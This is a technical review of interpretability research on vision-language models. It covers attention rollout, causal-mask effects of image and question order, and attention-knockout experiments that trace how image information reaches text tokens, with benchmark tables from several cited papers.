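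$$\hat{A} = 0.5\,A + 0.5\,I$$

Multiplying these matrices across the layers gives an estimate, for each position, of how much comes from each input token.

A simpler version is enough to show the effect. Suppose that the image comes first, so that the image positions hold only image content, and that in every layer each text position takes a share $c$ of its new content from the image. The rest comes from text positions, including itself, that all have the same mix. If $m_\ell$ is the share of a text position's content that traces back to the image after layer $\ell$, then

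$$m_\ell = c + (1-c)\,m_{\ell-1}, \qquad m_L = 1-(1-c)^L$$

With $c = 5\%$ and 28 layers, about 76% of the content at the text positions traces back to the image. However, $c$ is the image's share after the old hidden state is counted, so it is lower than the share of attention the image receives. Abnar and Zuidema weight attention and the old hidden state equally, so a token that gives 5% of its attention to the image takes only 2.5% of its new content from the image, and the total after 28 layers is about 51%. Even if every text token gave the image just 2.33% of its attention, Qwen2.5-VL's average for the last answer token, the total would reach about 28%.

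These percentages do not estimate how much image information a real model's text tokens hold. The calculation treats attention weights as proportions of information and ignores the lengths of the value vectors. It also assumes that the feed-forward steps leave the mix unchanged and that all text positions behave alike. It counts attention to a visual sink as image content, although sinks are nearly identical across images. The calculation does show that a small share in each layer is compatible with a large share overall.

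Abnar and Zuidema tested the full method, rollout, with some success. They trained a six-layer text model to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural, then measured each input word's importance by replacing it with a placeholder and checking how much the prediction changed. In the final layer, the rank correlation with importance was 0.29 for raw attention weights and 0.71 for rollout. On a sentiment task with a different model, they estimated importance from gradients instead, and every attention measure they tried correlated only weakly with it.

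Their model had no causal mask, and they warn that in a model with one, rollout will favour early tokens because more positions can attend to them. They recommend correcting for this first. The image comes early in a typical vision-language prompt, so an uncorrected rollout could easily exaggerate its influence. *AtMan* (2023) reports a related problem in a generative model that takes images, where rollout placed much of the attention on the last two image patches, possibly because of the mask. On a test with photographs, rollout reached a mean average precision of 43.6, compared with 65.5 for the paper's own method, which alters attention and observes the effect on the output. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) accordingly uses words such as "influence" only for what rollout calculates, not for the exact evolution of the hidden states.

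### Attention to the image in different layers

Researchers have measured how attention to the image changes with depth in several models, and their results seem at first to conflict. Liu, Chen and colleagues report that LLaVA-1.5-7B attends mainly to text in its early layers and shifts towards the image later. *Look on Demand* finds that in LLaVA-1.6-7B, image tokens receive more attention than text tokens only in the early layers. *On the Limits of Token Reduction for Efficient Unified Vision Language Training* (2026) reports that when VILA-U, a model that can both interpret and generate images, is interpreting an image, attention to the image falls sharply in deeper layers.

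Part of the disagreement comes from comparing different quantities. Liu, Chen and colleagues measure attention per token, while the other two results are totals for all image tokens. With 576 image tokens and 40 text tokens, the image receives more attention in total if each image token gets more than 7% of what a text token gets. *Look on Demand* reports both measures for the same model, and each text token receives much more attention than each image token.

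Which layers count as early also matters. According to Liu, Chen and colleagues, the first layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B spreads attention almost evenly over the patches, layers 6 to 11 give the image little attention, and layers 16 to 26 focus on small regions that usually contain the evidence for the answer. Dos Santos and colleagues found a roughly similar pattern in LLaVA and Idefics2 models, where attention per image token starts high, drops sharply, rises again in the middle layers and increases towards the end. Because they rescaled each curve to run from 0 to 1, their results show where attention to the image peaks but not how large it is.

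Attention to image tokens varies with the model and the task. InstructBLIP gives image tokens little attention in early layers and more in deeper ones. It is the only model in dos Santos and colleagues' attention analysis whose language model stayed frozen throughout training. When VILA-U generates images, its attention to image tokens stays high at every depth. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) finds that attention to the image also stays high through the middle and deep layers when a model reads text in a picture. According to the paper, differences in attention alone cannot explain the performance gaps between the designs it compares, because those gaps also depend on the quality of the representations at each layer.

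These measurements are most convincing as evidence of which part of a picture a model focuses on. Liu, Chen and colleagues used images in which annotators had marked the region containing the answer. A random patch from that region received more attention than a random patch from elsewhere 92% of the time in the four best layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, and 80% of the time in the best layers of Gemma-3-4B. When they highlighted the regions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended to and gave it the altered picture, its exact-match score on TextVQA rose from 85.9% to 90.3%, although they also added an instruction to use only words from the picture.

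A model may not use what it attends to. In the same study, deep layers attended more to the marked region than to the rest of the image even when the answer was wrong. *PlaM* (2026) interprets a larger attention mass on vision tokens as "stronger reliance" on them, while acknowledging that it does not guarantee better reasoning. The model's wrong answers in Liu, Chen and colleagues' study suggest that more attention may not even mean more reliance.

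An experiment by dos Santos and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They gave models prompts containing five example images with captions, followed by the image to describe. Replacing the example images with black ones did not substantially change how the models divided their attention among the parts of the prompt. A black image has none of the original content, so the attention a model gives to an image's tokens as a group cannot measure how much it learns from them.

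Changes in attention need to be interpreted as carefully as levels. In *Benchmarking and Mechanistic Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Cross-Depiction Assembly Instruction Alignment*, Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026) asked Qwen3-VL-8B to match video frames of furniture assembly to one of four diagrams. Across six layers, an average of 8.1% of the last token's attention went to the diagrams and 5.0% to the video. When they added a written description of each diagram, these shares fell to 3.9% and 3.3%. They interpret this as text diverting the model from the visual input.

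Some of that fall would occur even under uniform attention, because the descriptions lengthen the prompt. But uniform attention would reduce both shares by the same proportion, and the diagrams' share fell by 52% while the video's fell by 34%. The descriptions therefore seem to have drawn attention away from the diagrams in particular. The model may not be using less information about the diagrams, though, since the descriptions contain much of it in words.

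### Image content in text-to-text attention

The most serious problem for the separation assumption is that text-to-text attention, which counts as in-set, can carry image content. Suppose that in layer 10 the token "plate" attends to the patches that show the number plate and takes up some of their content. If the last token attends to "plate" in layer 20, it can receive the plate number without attending to the image. In the layer 20 attention matrix, this step appears as one text token attending to another.

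A simple rollout-style calculation shows how much attention weights can understate the image's contribution. Suppose that 20% of the content at the question tokens already comes from the image, and that the last token gives 2% of its attention to the image and 98% to the question. The last token then receives 2% of its content directly from the image and another 19.6% from the image through the question tokens. The two sets look almost separate if judged by the attention weights alone, yet more than a fifth of the incoming content is visual, and about nine-tenths of that arrives through attention between text tokens.

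Generated text shows, without any assumptions about hidden states, that text-to-text attention can carry image information. Once a model has written "a red car", the word "red" is a text token that depends on the picture. Later words can attend to it to keep the colour consistent, and all of that attention is text-to-text. In VILA-U, the deep layers that attend little to the image attend mainly to the instruction and the output. *On the Limits of Token Reduction* takes this as a sign that the image tokens are largely redundant at that depth. If so, it is probably because the text positions already hold what the model needs from the image, which would mean that image and text information are not separate.

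A model whose text positions already carry image content and a model that ignores the image would both show strong attention within each token set and weak attention to the image. Distinguishing them therefore requires an intervention, not just attention weights. Attention knockout shows that text positions do carry image content.

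## What the order of image and text rules out

When the image comes before the question, the causal mask prevents the question from affecting the image tokens in any layer, whatever weights the model has learned. A short induction over the layers proves this, so no experiment is needed.

### Why later text cannot change an image token

Take two prompts with the same car photo in positions 1 to $m$ and different questions after it, "What is the licence plate?" and "How many wheels does the car have?". Let $h_i^{\ell}$ be the hidden state at position $i$ and layer $\ell$ in the first run, and $g_i^{\ell}$ the corresponding state in the second. The claim is that

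$$h_i^{\ell} = g_i^{\ell} \quad \text{for every } i \le m \text{ and every } \ell$$

At the input ($\ell = 0$), this holds because the image encoder processes the photo without the question and so produces the same vectors in both runs. Suppose it holds at layer $\ell-1$. An image token at position $i$ attends only to positions 1 to $i$, whose hidden states are the same in both runs. The queries, keys and values at those positions therefore match, and so do the attention weights, since masked positions add exactly zero to the softmax's denominator. The attention output is the same, and so is the feed-forward output, which depends on position $i$ alone. The claim therefore holds at layer $\ell$ and, by induction, at every layer.

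Rotary position encoding does not affect the argument, because the image tokens keep their positions. DeepStack does not affect it either, because it adds only features from the image encoder. The same is true of causal linear attention, because its running summary covers only earlier tokens. A system prompt before the image also makes no difference, as long as it is the same in both runs.

In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) confirmed the prediction in Qwen3-VL-8B. They showed the model a picture of a living room with football on the television and a sleeping cat, and asked either which sport was on or what the cat was doing. When the image came first, the image tokens' hidden states for the two questions had a cosine similarity of 1.000 at every layer. When the question came first, the similarity fell with depth to 0.825.

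The image tokens therefore receive no information from the question, although the question tokens can still receive information from the image. For MINER's neuron labels, this means activations at image positions cannot reflect a question that follows the image.

This order also means that image tokens cannot select the content relevant to the question. Their keys and values are the same whether the user asks about the plate or the wheels, so an application could store them and reuse them for any number of questions. Any selection happens in the later tokens, whose queries depend on the question.

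A model can still learn which parts of an image tend to be useful. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* trains a small gate to delete image tokens after the fifth layer of Gemma 3, where the image tokens contain no information from the question. With 80% of them deleted, the model scored 68.8 on ChartQA (questions about charts), compared with 62.2 when it kept the tokens that received the most attention. The gate was trained separately for each task, so it could learn what chart questions usually require, but it could not choose tokens based on which bar a particular question was about.

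### Text before the image

The induction shows only that image tokens are unaffected by text that comes after them. Text before the image can change them, and a system prompt is the mildest case. Abhinandan and colleagues compared Qwen3-VL's image tokens in a normal prompt with those for the image alone, and found a mean cosine similarity of 0.91 at layer 18. When they moved the image in front of the system prompt, the similarity was exactly 1. Their system prompt was a generic description of a helpful assistant, so it contained no information about the user's question. An instruction such as "read the licence plate" in the same place could add that information to the image tokens.

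In a conversation with several images, each image's tokens can attend to everything before them. The representation of a photo in the first turn doesn't change with later questions, but that of a photo in the third turn can include information from the two earlier turns. *DeepSpeed-VisualChat* (2023) prevents this with a mask that lets visual tokens attend only to themselves, on the grounds that the image encoder has already processed them. In that model, text doesn't affect the image representations, wherever the image appears in the conversation.

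Models that generate images after text reverse the usual order. If the prompt is "a red car", the generated image tokens can attend to the prompt's tokens, which cannot depend on the picture. The image tokens almost certainly use the text, because pictures could not reliably match their prompts otherwise.

### Putting the question first

In most models, placing the question before the image lowers accuracy, even though the question can then also influence the image tokens. Gupta and Gandelsman (2026), in *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models*, found a gap of 6 to 26 percentage points between the two orders in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks. Abhinandan and colleagues found the same tendency in four of five models. The table gives some results from both papers, in per cent. NaturalBench counts a group of four image-question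 pairs as correct only if the model gets all four right.

| Benchmark | Model | Image first | Question first |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalBench | Qwen3-VL-8B | 35.1 | 27.0 |
| NaturalBench | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 27.7 | 10.2 |
| NaturalBench | InternVL3-8B | 35.5 | 27.6 |
| NaturalBench | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 12.3 | 0.0 |
| NaturalBench | Gemma-3-27B | 22.6 | 23.2 |
| MMStar | InternVL2-8B | 61.6 | 35.5 |
| MMStar | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.1 | 45.3 |
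| MMStar | Qwen3-VL-8B | 63.9 | 44.9 |

LLaVA-1.5 scored zero because it answered "Yes" to everything.

The question can still affect the image tokens despite these scores. Abhinandan and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to hidden states, to find the word closest to each image patch. When the question was whether an adult was chasing a child, the closest words for some patches changed from "boy" and "running" to "ahead" and "chase", though the model still answered incorrectly.

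It is unclear how specific this influence is. In the living-room example, 92–96% of the change in the image tokens was common to both questions, and only about 5% depended on which question was asked. The change was also spread over the whole picture rather than concentrated on the television or the cat. Most of it may reflect the presence of some text before the image. However, Abhinandan and colleagues present this single picture only as an illustration.

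They attribute the lower accuracy with the question first to the last token, which is separated from the question by hundreds of image tokens. On pairs that the model got right only with the image first, the last token's attention to the question peaked at 14.8% with the image first and 6.8% with the question first. On a separate set of 250 yes/no pairs, they then blocked the last token's attention to either the question or the image in every layer. With the question first, blocking attention to the question made no significant difference to accuracy, while blocking attention to the image lowered it by 9.6 points. With the image first, blocking attention to the question lowered accuracy by 5.6 points, and blocking attention to the image did not lower it.

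The question-first result could mean that the model neglects the question, or that the question reached the last token through the image tokens or any text tokens after the image, since the experiment left both routes open. Blocking also had little room to lower accuracy because the sample was difficult. Even without blocking, the model got only 58–59% of the pairs right, compared with 75–79% on the full benchmark.

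Gupta and Gandelsman's results suggest that the deficit comes from training and not from the order itself. For each test item, they took a few gradient steps to bring the model's question-first prediction closer to its own image-first prediction, without using the correct answer. This raised InternVL2-8B's question-first score on MMStar from 35.5% to 61.5%, almost exactly its image-first score. Replacing question-first hidden states with image-first ones in a band of middle layers also restored accuracy, but doing so in early layers had almost no effect. Retraining different layers located the problem less clearly, since every range they tried, from layers 5–9 to layers 20–24, recovered at least 25 points.

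### Asking twice

Repeating the question before and after the image gives a better test of whether letting image tokens attend to the question helps. The image tokens are then the same as in the question-first prompt, by the same induction, and the last token still has a copy of the question nearby. If the question's influence on the image tokens is useful, this prompt should do better than one with the question only at the end.

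Repeating the question before and after the image sometimes improves accuracy. Qwen3-VL-8B improved from 31.8% to 37.5% on Winoground, which tests whether a model can match images to captions that use the same words in different orders. Its score barely changed on NaturalBench (35.1% and 35.0%) and fell from 83.4% to 82.1% on the open-ended questions of VQAv2. On NaturalBench, Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 27.7% to 19.1%, while Gemma-3-27B rose from 22.6% to 25.3%. Even the gains may not come from image tokens attending to the question, because the repetition itself could help. Testing a prompt with both copies of the question after the image would show how much repetition alone helps.

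Abhinandan and colleagues also repeated the image, in the order image, question, image, question. The second copy can attend to the question and to every patch of the first copy. This raised Qwen3-VL's NaturalBench score to 37.4% and its Winoground score to 40.3%. They attribute much of the benefit to the second copy's access to the whole image, since under a causal mask the early patches of a single copy cannot attend to later ones. That can't be the full explanation, because Gemma 3's image tokens can already attend to the whole image, and adding the second copy still raised its Winoground score from 25.3% to 31.8%.

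### Letting image tokens look ahead

The one-way separation holds as long as image tokens cannot attend to the question, even if they attend to each other in both directions. Gemma 3's mask meets this condition because it is bidirectional only within an image, and *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) and *From Drop-off to Recovery* (2026) introduce masks of the same kind. The induction still works for such a model if it treats the image as one block, because every position that an image token can attend to has the same hidden state in both runs.

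PaliGemma, by contrast, uses full attention over the image and the prompt, with a causal mask only for the answer. Beyer, Steiner and colleagues (2024) say in *PaliGemma* that this lets image tokens "lookahead" at the task and update their representations accordingly. The induction therefore fails in the first layer, where a patch on the number plate can already attend to the word "plate". The encoder of T5Gemma 2, a related model, also allows this. However, we can tell from the mask only what information image tokens could use, not whether they use it.

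In *Seeing is Understanding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing the effect. They fine-tuned models with a mask that lets image tokens attend to the question but keeps attention among image tokens causal. They compared this with an ordinary causal mask, with training on both orders of image and text, and with a mask that allows full attention within the image only. In all four conditions, the image came first at test time. The table shows some of the scores for the models built on Llama-3.2-3B.

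| Benchmark | Causal mask | Trained on both orders | Full attention within the image | Image can attend to question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE (is an object present?) | 74.9 | 77.0 | 77.3 | 79.2 |
| CV-Bench 2D (counting, positions) | 40.4 | 46.7 | 47.2 | 50.4 |
| MMBench (general questions) | 57.2 | 46.9 | 60.7 | 64.6 |
| MMMU (college-level questions) | 23.4 | 23.9 | 28.5 | 37.1 |

Letting image tokens attend to the question gave better results than the causal mask on all 12 benchmarks, and it also did so with the two other language models. The training data and settings were the same, so the added attention evidently helped.

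It is less clear that the new links helped by giving the image tokens information about the question. On CV-Bench 2D, full attention within the image produced about two-thirds of the gain, and training on both orders produced nearly as much, although in neither case could the image tokens attend to the question at test time. The new links also let early patches get information indirectly from the rest of the image. A question token can take in information from the last patch in one layer, and the first patch can attend to that question token in the next. Some of the benefit may therefore come from image content that merely passes through the question's positions.

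The attention measurements do not settle this either. Image tokens gave the most attention to the question's nouns on POPE (0.24) and much less on MMMU, a knowledge benchmark (0.08). Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model adapts to the task. But all three models improved much more on MMMU than on POPE.

Loosening the mask without retraining gives mixed results. In *Rethinking Causal Mask Attention for Vision-Language Inference*, Pei, Huang and colleagues (2025) let the image tokens of LLaVA models attend to later text, to later image tokens or to both. On TextVQA, access to later text raised the 7B model's score from 32.0% to 38.5%, and Pei and colleagues argue that this text helps the model interpret writing in the picture. But access to later image tokens alone produced the same score, and access to both gave 40.0%. In the 13B model, each of the three changes lowered the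 score on OCR-VQA, another test of reading text in images, from 45.5% to 41.5%.

Image tokens that can attend to the question change in response to it, but these experiments do not show that the model uses this change to answer. A more direct test would give the image tokens one question and the later text tokens another. If accuracy were lower than when the two questions matched, the information about the question in the image tokens would matter for the answer.

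## What happens when text is stopped from attending to the image

When the image comes first, text-to-image attention is the only link between the two token sets, and attention knockout blocks it. This tests whether the model needs the image information that reaches the text positions.

### How attention knockout works

Zhang and colleagues adapted the technique from Geva and colleagues, who had used it in 2023 to trace how a text-only language model recalls facts. It starts with two groups of positions: the sources $S$, which hold the information, and the receivers $R$, which should no longer get it. To keep the photo from the question in the car example, $S$ contains positions 1 to 576 and $R$ contains positions 577 to 584. In the chosen layers, the mask then becomes

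$$M_{ij} = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if } j > i, \text{ or if } i \in R \text{ and } j \in S \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This closes the links from $R$ to $S$ in every head. All other links stay open, and the model's trained weights do not change.

A knockout also increases attention to the remaining tokens, because each token's attention weights must add up to 1. If the token "plate" had 20% of its attention on the image, its weights on the text grow by a quarter, and if it had 90%, they grow tenfold. Part of the effect can therefore come from the larger text weights rather than the missing image.

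To measure the effect, researchers record the probability $p_1$ of the answer in a normal run and its probability $p_2$ with the altered mask. The relative change is

$$\Delta = \frac{p_2 - p_1}{p_1} \times 100$$

If the probability falls from 0.80 to 0.32, the relative change is −60%. The model may still give the same answer if no other token now has a probability above 0.32.

A knockout closes only direct links, so the model may still use the sources even when the change is small. When Abhinandan and colleagues stopped the last token from attending to the question, it still received some of the question's content through punctuation and other tokens in between, which had copied that content in early layers. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) describes a similar leak in conversations, where the stored states of earlier turns keep their image information even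 if the current question cannot attend to the image. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that a large change shows that the model does worse without a path, but does not prove that the model uses that path in a normal run.

### Two drops in the LLaVA models

In experiments published in November 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested four LLaVA models: the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5, from 2023, and two successors from 2024. The questions came from GQA, a dataset about everyday photographs whose answers are single words or short phrases. They chose six question types on which LLaVA-1.5-13b was more than 80% accurate and kept image-question pairs that most of the models answered correctly, averaging about 920 per type.

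| Question type | Example | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Choose an attribute | What was used to make the door, wood or metal? | 1,000 |
| Choose a category | Which piece of furniture is striated, bed or door? | 1,000 |
| Choose a relation | Is the door to the right or to the left of the bed? | 964 |
| Compare attributes | What is common to the bike and the dog? | 570 |
| Logical question about objects | Are there either women or men that are running? | 991 |
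| Query an attribute | In which part of the image is the dog? | 1,000 |

Researchers stopped the question tokens from attending to the image in a window of nine layers, centred on each layer in turn. In LLaVA-1.5-13b, which has 40 layers, centring the window on one of the lowest layers (roughly 0 to 4) reduced the answer's probability by about 60% on average over the six question types. A second drop near layer 10 averaged about 21% for four of the types and was smaller for the comparison and logical questions.

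These layer numbers are approximate because a window centred on layer 10 covers layers 6 to 14. On one question type, Zhang and colleagues also tried windows of 1 to 15 layers. The two drops were present at every width but gradually merged as the windows widened. Results were similar for the other three models and for two datasets whose questions require outside knowledge.

A second set of knockouts blocked attention from only the last token. Blocking its attention to the question in the middle layers lowered the answer's probability by up to about 30% on the attribute choices. Blocking its attention to the image made almost no difference, except for a slight drop on questions such as where the dog is. On these tasks, the last token therefore seems to get most of its image information from the question tokens. Zhang and colleagues also applied the logit lens to the last token. The correct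 answer's probability rose from near zero to between 20% and 70% around the middle layers, just after image information had reached the question tokens, which fits this explanation.

This is already a serious problem for the separation assumption. If a model's text positions held only text information, blocking its question tokens from attending to the image would not hurt its performance, apart from any side effects of the knockout itself.

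### Whether only question-related content crosses

The hypothesis behind MINER allows some information to cross between image and text if it is a small portion and related to the question. One of Zhang and colleagues' experiments bears on this directly, though they did not set out to test it. GQA marks each object's position with a box, so they could separate the patches showing the objects named in the question from the rest and block each group separately.

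Blocking the other patches accounted for most of the first drop, and blocking the object patches for most of the second. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the question tokens first take in a general representation of the whole picture and then add details of the objects the question is about.

The first stage counts against the hypothesis. If the question is whether a door is made of wood or metal, the patches outside the door might show a bed, a wall and the floor. If the model passed on only what the question required, blocking the text's attention to these patches should do little harm at any depth. In the lowest layers of LLaVA-1.5-13b, blocking them did more harm than blocking the door patches.

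The causal mask is another reason to expect some general image content to pass to the text tokens. The first word of a question cannot attend to the words after it, so any image content it takes up cannot depend on the rest of the question. In "What was used to make the door, wood or metal?", the tokens before "door" cannot use that word to select the patches that show the door. If they take up image content, they must select it on some other basis.

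However, a patch outside the boxes may still hold content related to the question. To say which part of the image the dog is in, a model needs to know how far the picture extends around the dog. The image encoder has also mixed information between patches, so a patch next to the door may describe part of the door. The few patches with very long vectors are a particular concern, because earlier research found that such patches hold information about the whole image. Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment without these patches, which averaged 3.3 of the 576, and still found the two stages. The most extreme patches therefore don't explain the result, but the milder mixing in the other patches still could.

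The amount of information that flows in the first stage also varies between models. Less flowed from the other patches to the question in LLaVA-1.5-7b than in the 13b model, even though the two share an image encoder and differ mainly in their language models.

### Missing information or a damaged model

A critic could reply that the first drop has little to do with image content. A language model's lowest layers are still processing each word's meaning in context. Interfering with attention there might damage the question's hidden states enough to make the correct answer less likely, whatever the picture showed.

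Some results from Zhang and colleagues fit this explanation. In one experiment, they set the attention output at the question positions to zero over nine consecutive layers, then compared the ten likeliest words at each position with those of the intact model. The overlap fell by about 60% when they started at the first layer, but by only about 10% at the last. Early hidden states are therefore much more sensitive to interference in general. Wider windows also lowered answer probability further, which they attribute to the model's reduced ability to put its input in context. Because almost all the answers in the sample were correct, nearly any disturbance would have lowered their probability.

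By contrast, blocking the last token's attention to the image or to itself in the same early layers changed almost nothing. But these knockouts are fairly weak controls, because they alter a single row of the attention matrix, while blocking the question tokens' attention alters a row for every question token.

Comparing the two groups of patches is more informative. When the objects in the question cover less than half of the picture, blocking them removes fewer links than blocking everything else. But near layer 10, blocking the objects had the larger effect, so the amount of attention removed cannot explain the second drop. In the lowest layers, blocking everything else had the larger effect. This could be because the model takes in general image content there, or only because removing more links disrupted the model more. The evidence that content passes from image to text is therefore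 stronger for question-related content than for other content.

Applying the same early knockout to a question that doesn't depend on the picture, such as the capital of France, would help decide between the two explanations. If the answer's probability also fell by 60%, the cause would have to be interference. Causal patching is another way to distinguish them, since it leaves the links open and changes the content that passes through them.

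### Describing a picture from the query tokens

Correct statements about a picture are stronger evidence than errors, because a damaged model would not name the right objects by accident. In *What's in the Image?* (2024), Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel asked InternVL2-76B, a large open model of that year, to "describe the image" for 80 photographs. They stopped the generated words from attending to the image in every layer but let the prompt's tokens (the query tokens) keep attending to it, so any information about the picture had to pass through the query tokens.

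The model still produced recognisable descriptions. For a photo of a black cat in a bathroom sink, it mentioned the cat and the sink but left out the tap, the mouthwash and the toothpaste. For another photo, it mentioned a Marine officer with sunglasses but described his white cap as black and left out his smartphone.

To score the descriptions, Kaduri and colleagues had GPT-4 list the objects in the original description and in the one produced under the knockout. Precision is the share of objects in the new description that also appear in the original, recall is the share of the original objects that survive, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The cat description had a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/7, which gives an F1 of about 0.44. The average over the 80 photographs was 0.4. Without any effective knockout the score was only about 0.8, because matching objects between two texts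 is ambiguous, so the query tokens preserved roughly half of what the measure could detect. (In a check against human raters, GPT-4 was right about whether a description contained an object 95.7% of the time.)

The query had not mentioned cats or sinks, so this information in its tokens must have come from the image tokens. It is less clear whether this also contradicts the weaker claim that only question-related content passes from image to text, because a request to describe the image makes almost everything in it relevant.

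A second test reused the query tokens for other questions. After the model had processed an image with "describe the image", Kaduri and colleagues kept only the query tokens' stored keys and values and asked yes/no questions from MME, a benchmark of visual perception. Average accuracy was 61%, compared with 85% when the model had the image. Guessing would give about 50%, and the average hides large differences:

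| MME task | With the image | Query tokens only |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | 83.5% | 73.5% |
| Artwork | 86.9% | 72.5% |
| Celebrity | 83.2% | 70.0% |
| Position | 80.0% | 53.3% |
| Colour | 86.7% | 46.7% |
| Count | 81.7% | 46.7% |

The query tokens evidently held a picture's overall character, and sometimes a person's identity, but little usable information about colours, positions or numbers. For such details, the generated words apparently attend to the image itself. Kaduri and colleagues examined objects that had disappeared under the knockout. In the middle layers of the intact model, attention from the words for these objects peaked on or right next to the object up to 73% of the time.

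The reverse knockout had a larger effect. When the query tokens couldn't attend to the image in any layer but the generated words still could, F1 fell to 0. Kaduri and colleagues take this as evidence that the compressed description in the query tokens is essential. But the model claimed to have no access to the image, refused the request, or repeated "I'm sorry" until the end of its output, rather than giving a poor description. A model trained to refuse when a user forgets to attach a picture might behave this way if the query tokens contained no sign of one. The failure shows that the query tokens need some information from the image, but we can't infer how much from a score of 0.

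Their layer-by-layer results also bear on whether early knockouts break a model. When they let InternVL2's query tokens and generated words attend to the image only in layers 20 to 40, about a quarter of the network, F1 stayed between 0.75 and 0.81. Blocking all attention from text to image in the first 20 layers therefore did no visible damage, which weakens the critic's reply as a general claim. It also shows that InternVL2 can manage without an early stage, since later layers took up nearly everything it needed from the image. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, layers 4 to 20 mattered most, which is compatible with the first drop Zhang and colleagues found because their lowest windows extended beyond layer 4.

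### Longer answers and newer models

A relative change in probability is easy to interpret for an answer of one token. For a long answer it quickly becomes useless, because the probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Saporita, Pipoli and colleagues (2026), in *FG-TRACER*, give the example of a 125-token answer, the average length in their experiments on charts. If a knockout lowers every token's probability by 5%, the probability of the whole answer falls by 99.84%. They therefore take the $L$-th root for an answer of $L$ tokens before comparing:

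$$\Delta = \frac{\hat{p}^{1/L} - p^{1/L}}{p^{1/L}} \times 100$$

Here $p$ and $\hat{p}$ are the probabilities of the whole answer without and with the knockout. In the example, the change is now −5%.

With this measure, they repeated the nine-layer knockouts on questions about writing in images, captions, and step-by-step answers about charts. LLaVA-1.5-13B again took up image information in two stages, starting in its earliest layers. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model from 2025, did so in one stage in its middle layers. (The third model, Llama 3.2-Vision, also had a single stage, but it receives images through separate cross-attention layers.)

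A nine-layer window covers almost a third of Qwen2.5-VL's 28 layers, so it could have merged two neighbouring stages into one, but it is unlikely to have hidden a large drop in the lowest layers. The results from this newer model confirm that text tokens take up image information, but not that they start with general information about the whole picture. LLaVA's first stage is evidence against the hypothesis that only question-related content passes from image to text tokens, but this evidence may therefore apply only to an older family of models.

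Saporita and colleagues also measured the knockout's effect on individual words. In Qwen2.5-VL's captions, blocking text from attending to the image lowered the probability of "next" by 53% and "another" by 55%, but "of" by only 5%. They conclude that words for relationships and context depend heavily on the image, while grammatical words follow from the text. This is plausible for "next", which describes how objects are arranged. But in answers about charts, some of the largest drops were for words that describe nothing visible, such as "examine" (−62% in Qwen2.5-VL) and "first" (−66% in LLaVA-1.5). Many words can start a reasoning step, so a slight disturbance may be enough to shift the model from one to another, whereas few words other than "of" fit after "a plate". The size of a word's drop may therefore partly reflect how predictable the word was before the knockout.

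Once the model has written out its reasoning, it depends less on the image. When Saporita and colleagues supplied the complete reasoning as input and measured only the short final answer, blocking text from attending to the image had much less effect in all three models, and almost none in Qwen2.5-VL and Llama 3.2-Vision. By then, the generated text contained the image information needed for the answer.

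Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026), in *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, varied the timing of the knockout instead of the layer. Each prompt contained a photo of a fruit and an unrelated arithmetic puzzle in text, and the model had to complete the sentence "The fruit in the image is" before solving the puzzle. They blocked attention to the image either while the model produced the fruit's name or while it produced the preceding words. A narrow block applied only to the current position. A total block also applied to every earlier position after the image, so those tokens could not pass on image information. The table gives the percentage of fruits that the models identified correctly.

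| Block | LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | LLaVA-OneVision 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 65.3 |
| Narrow, at the fruit's name | 6.4 | 33.4 | 36.1 | 46.7 |
| Total, at the fruit's name | 31.1 | 15.0 | 37.3 | 28.5 |
| Total, at the words before it | 69.1 | 70.9 | 65.5 | 69.5 |

The last row provides a control that the early LLaVA experiments lacked. The same total block did no harm a few words earlier, so cutting text off from the image does not disable these models in general, but it does matter when they have to identify the fruit.

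In the two 7B models, accuracy was about 18 points higher under the narrow block than under the total one. The difference suggests how much the other text tokens contributed when the current position could not attend to the image. Such comparisons need care, because the smallest model did worse under the narrow block. It more often answered that there was no fruit or gave a noun from the puzzle instead, as in "the fruit in the image is money". Gupta and colleagues attribute the correct answers under the total block mainly to guessing (LLaVA-OneVision 7B was strongly biased toward apples and bananas) and to recovery, when a Qwen model first answered that the picture did not show the right fruit and then named it anyway.

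Another of their knockouts suggests that redistributing attention doesn't necessarily do much harm. In an example from LLaVA-OneVision 7B, the first token of the prompt, an uninformative formatting marker, received around 30% of the attention. Blocking attention to it throughout the answer raised fruit accuracy from 64.9% to 71.1%. At least in this model, a drop in accuracy after blocking the image is therefore more likely to reflect missing content than redistributed attention.

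The task also affects where image information enters the text. Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *From Vision to Language*, gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B short videos with two Italian descriptions, one correct and one with a small but crucial error. They blocked different parts of the prompt from attending to the video in all layers and compared the probabilities the models gave the two descriptions. Visual information entered mainly at the answer options, and nouns played an important part. This makes sense, because the instruction was always to choose the correct description and didn't hint at what to look for. The results on the order of events are harder to interpret. Even with no attention blocked, the models preferred the wrong description in more than half of these cases, possibly because they favour certain time expressions whatever the video shows.

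### Earlier questions that help later ones

The most extensive evidence from recent models comes from prompts with several questions about one image. In *Read Together, Answer Apart*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) put up to 16 questions after each of 100 detailed photographs and compared the answers with those the same model gave to each question alone. Across 22 open models, asking the questions together corrected between 15.4% and 29.8% of the answers that had been wrong, but also made some correct answers wrong.

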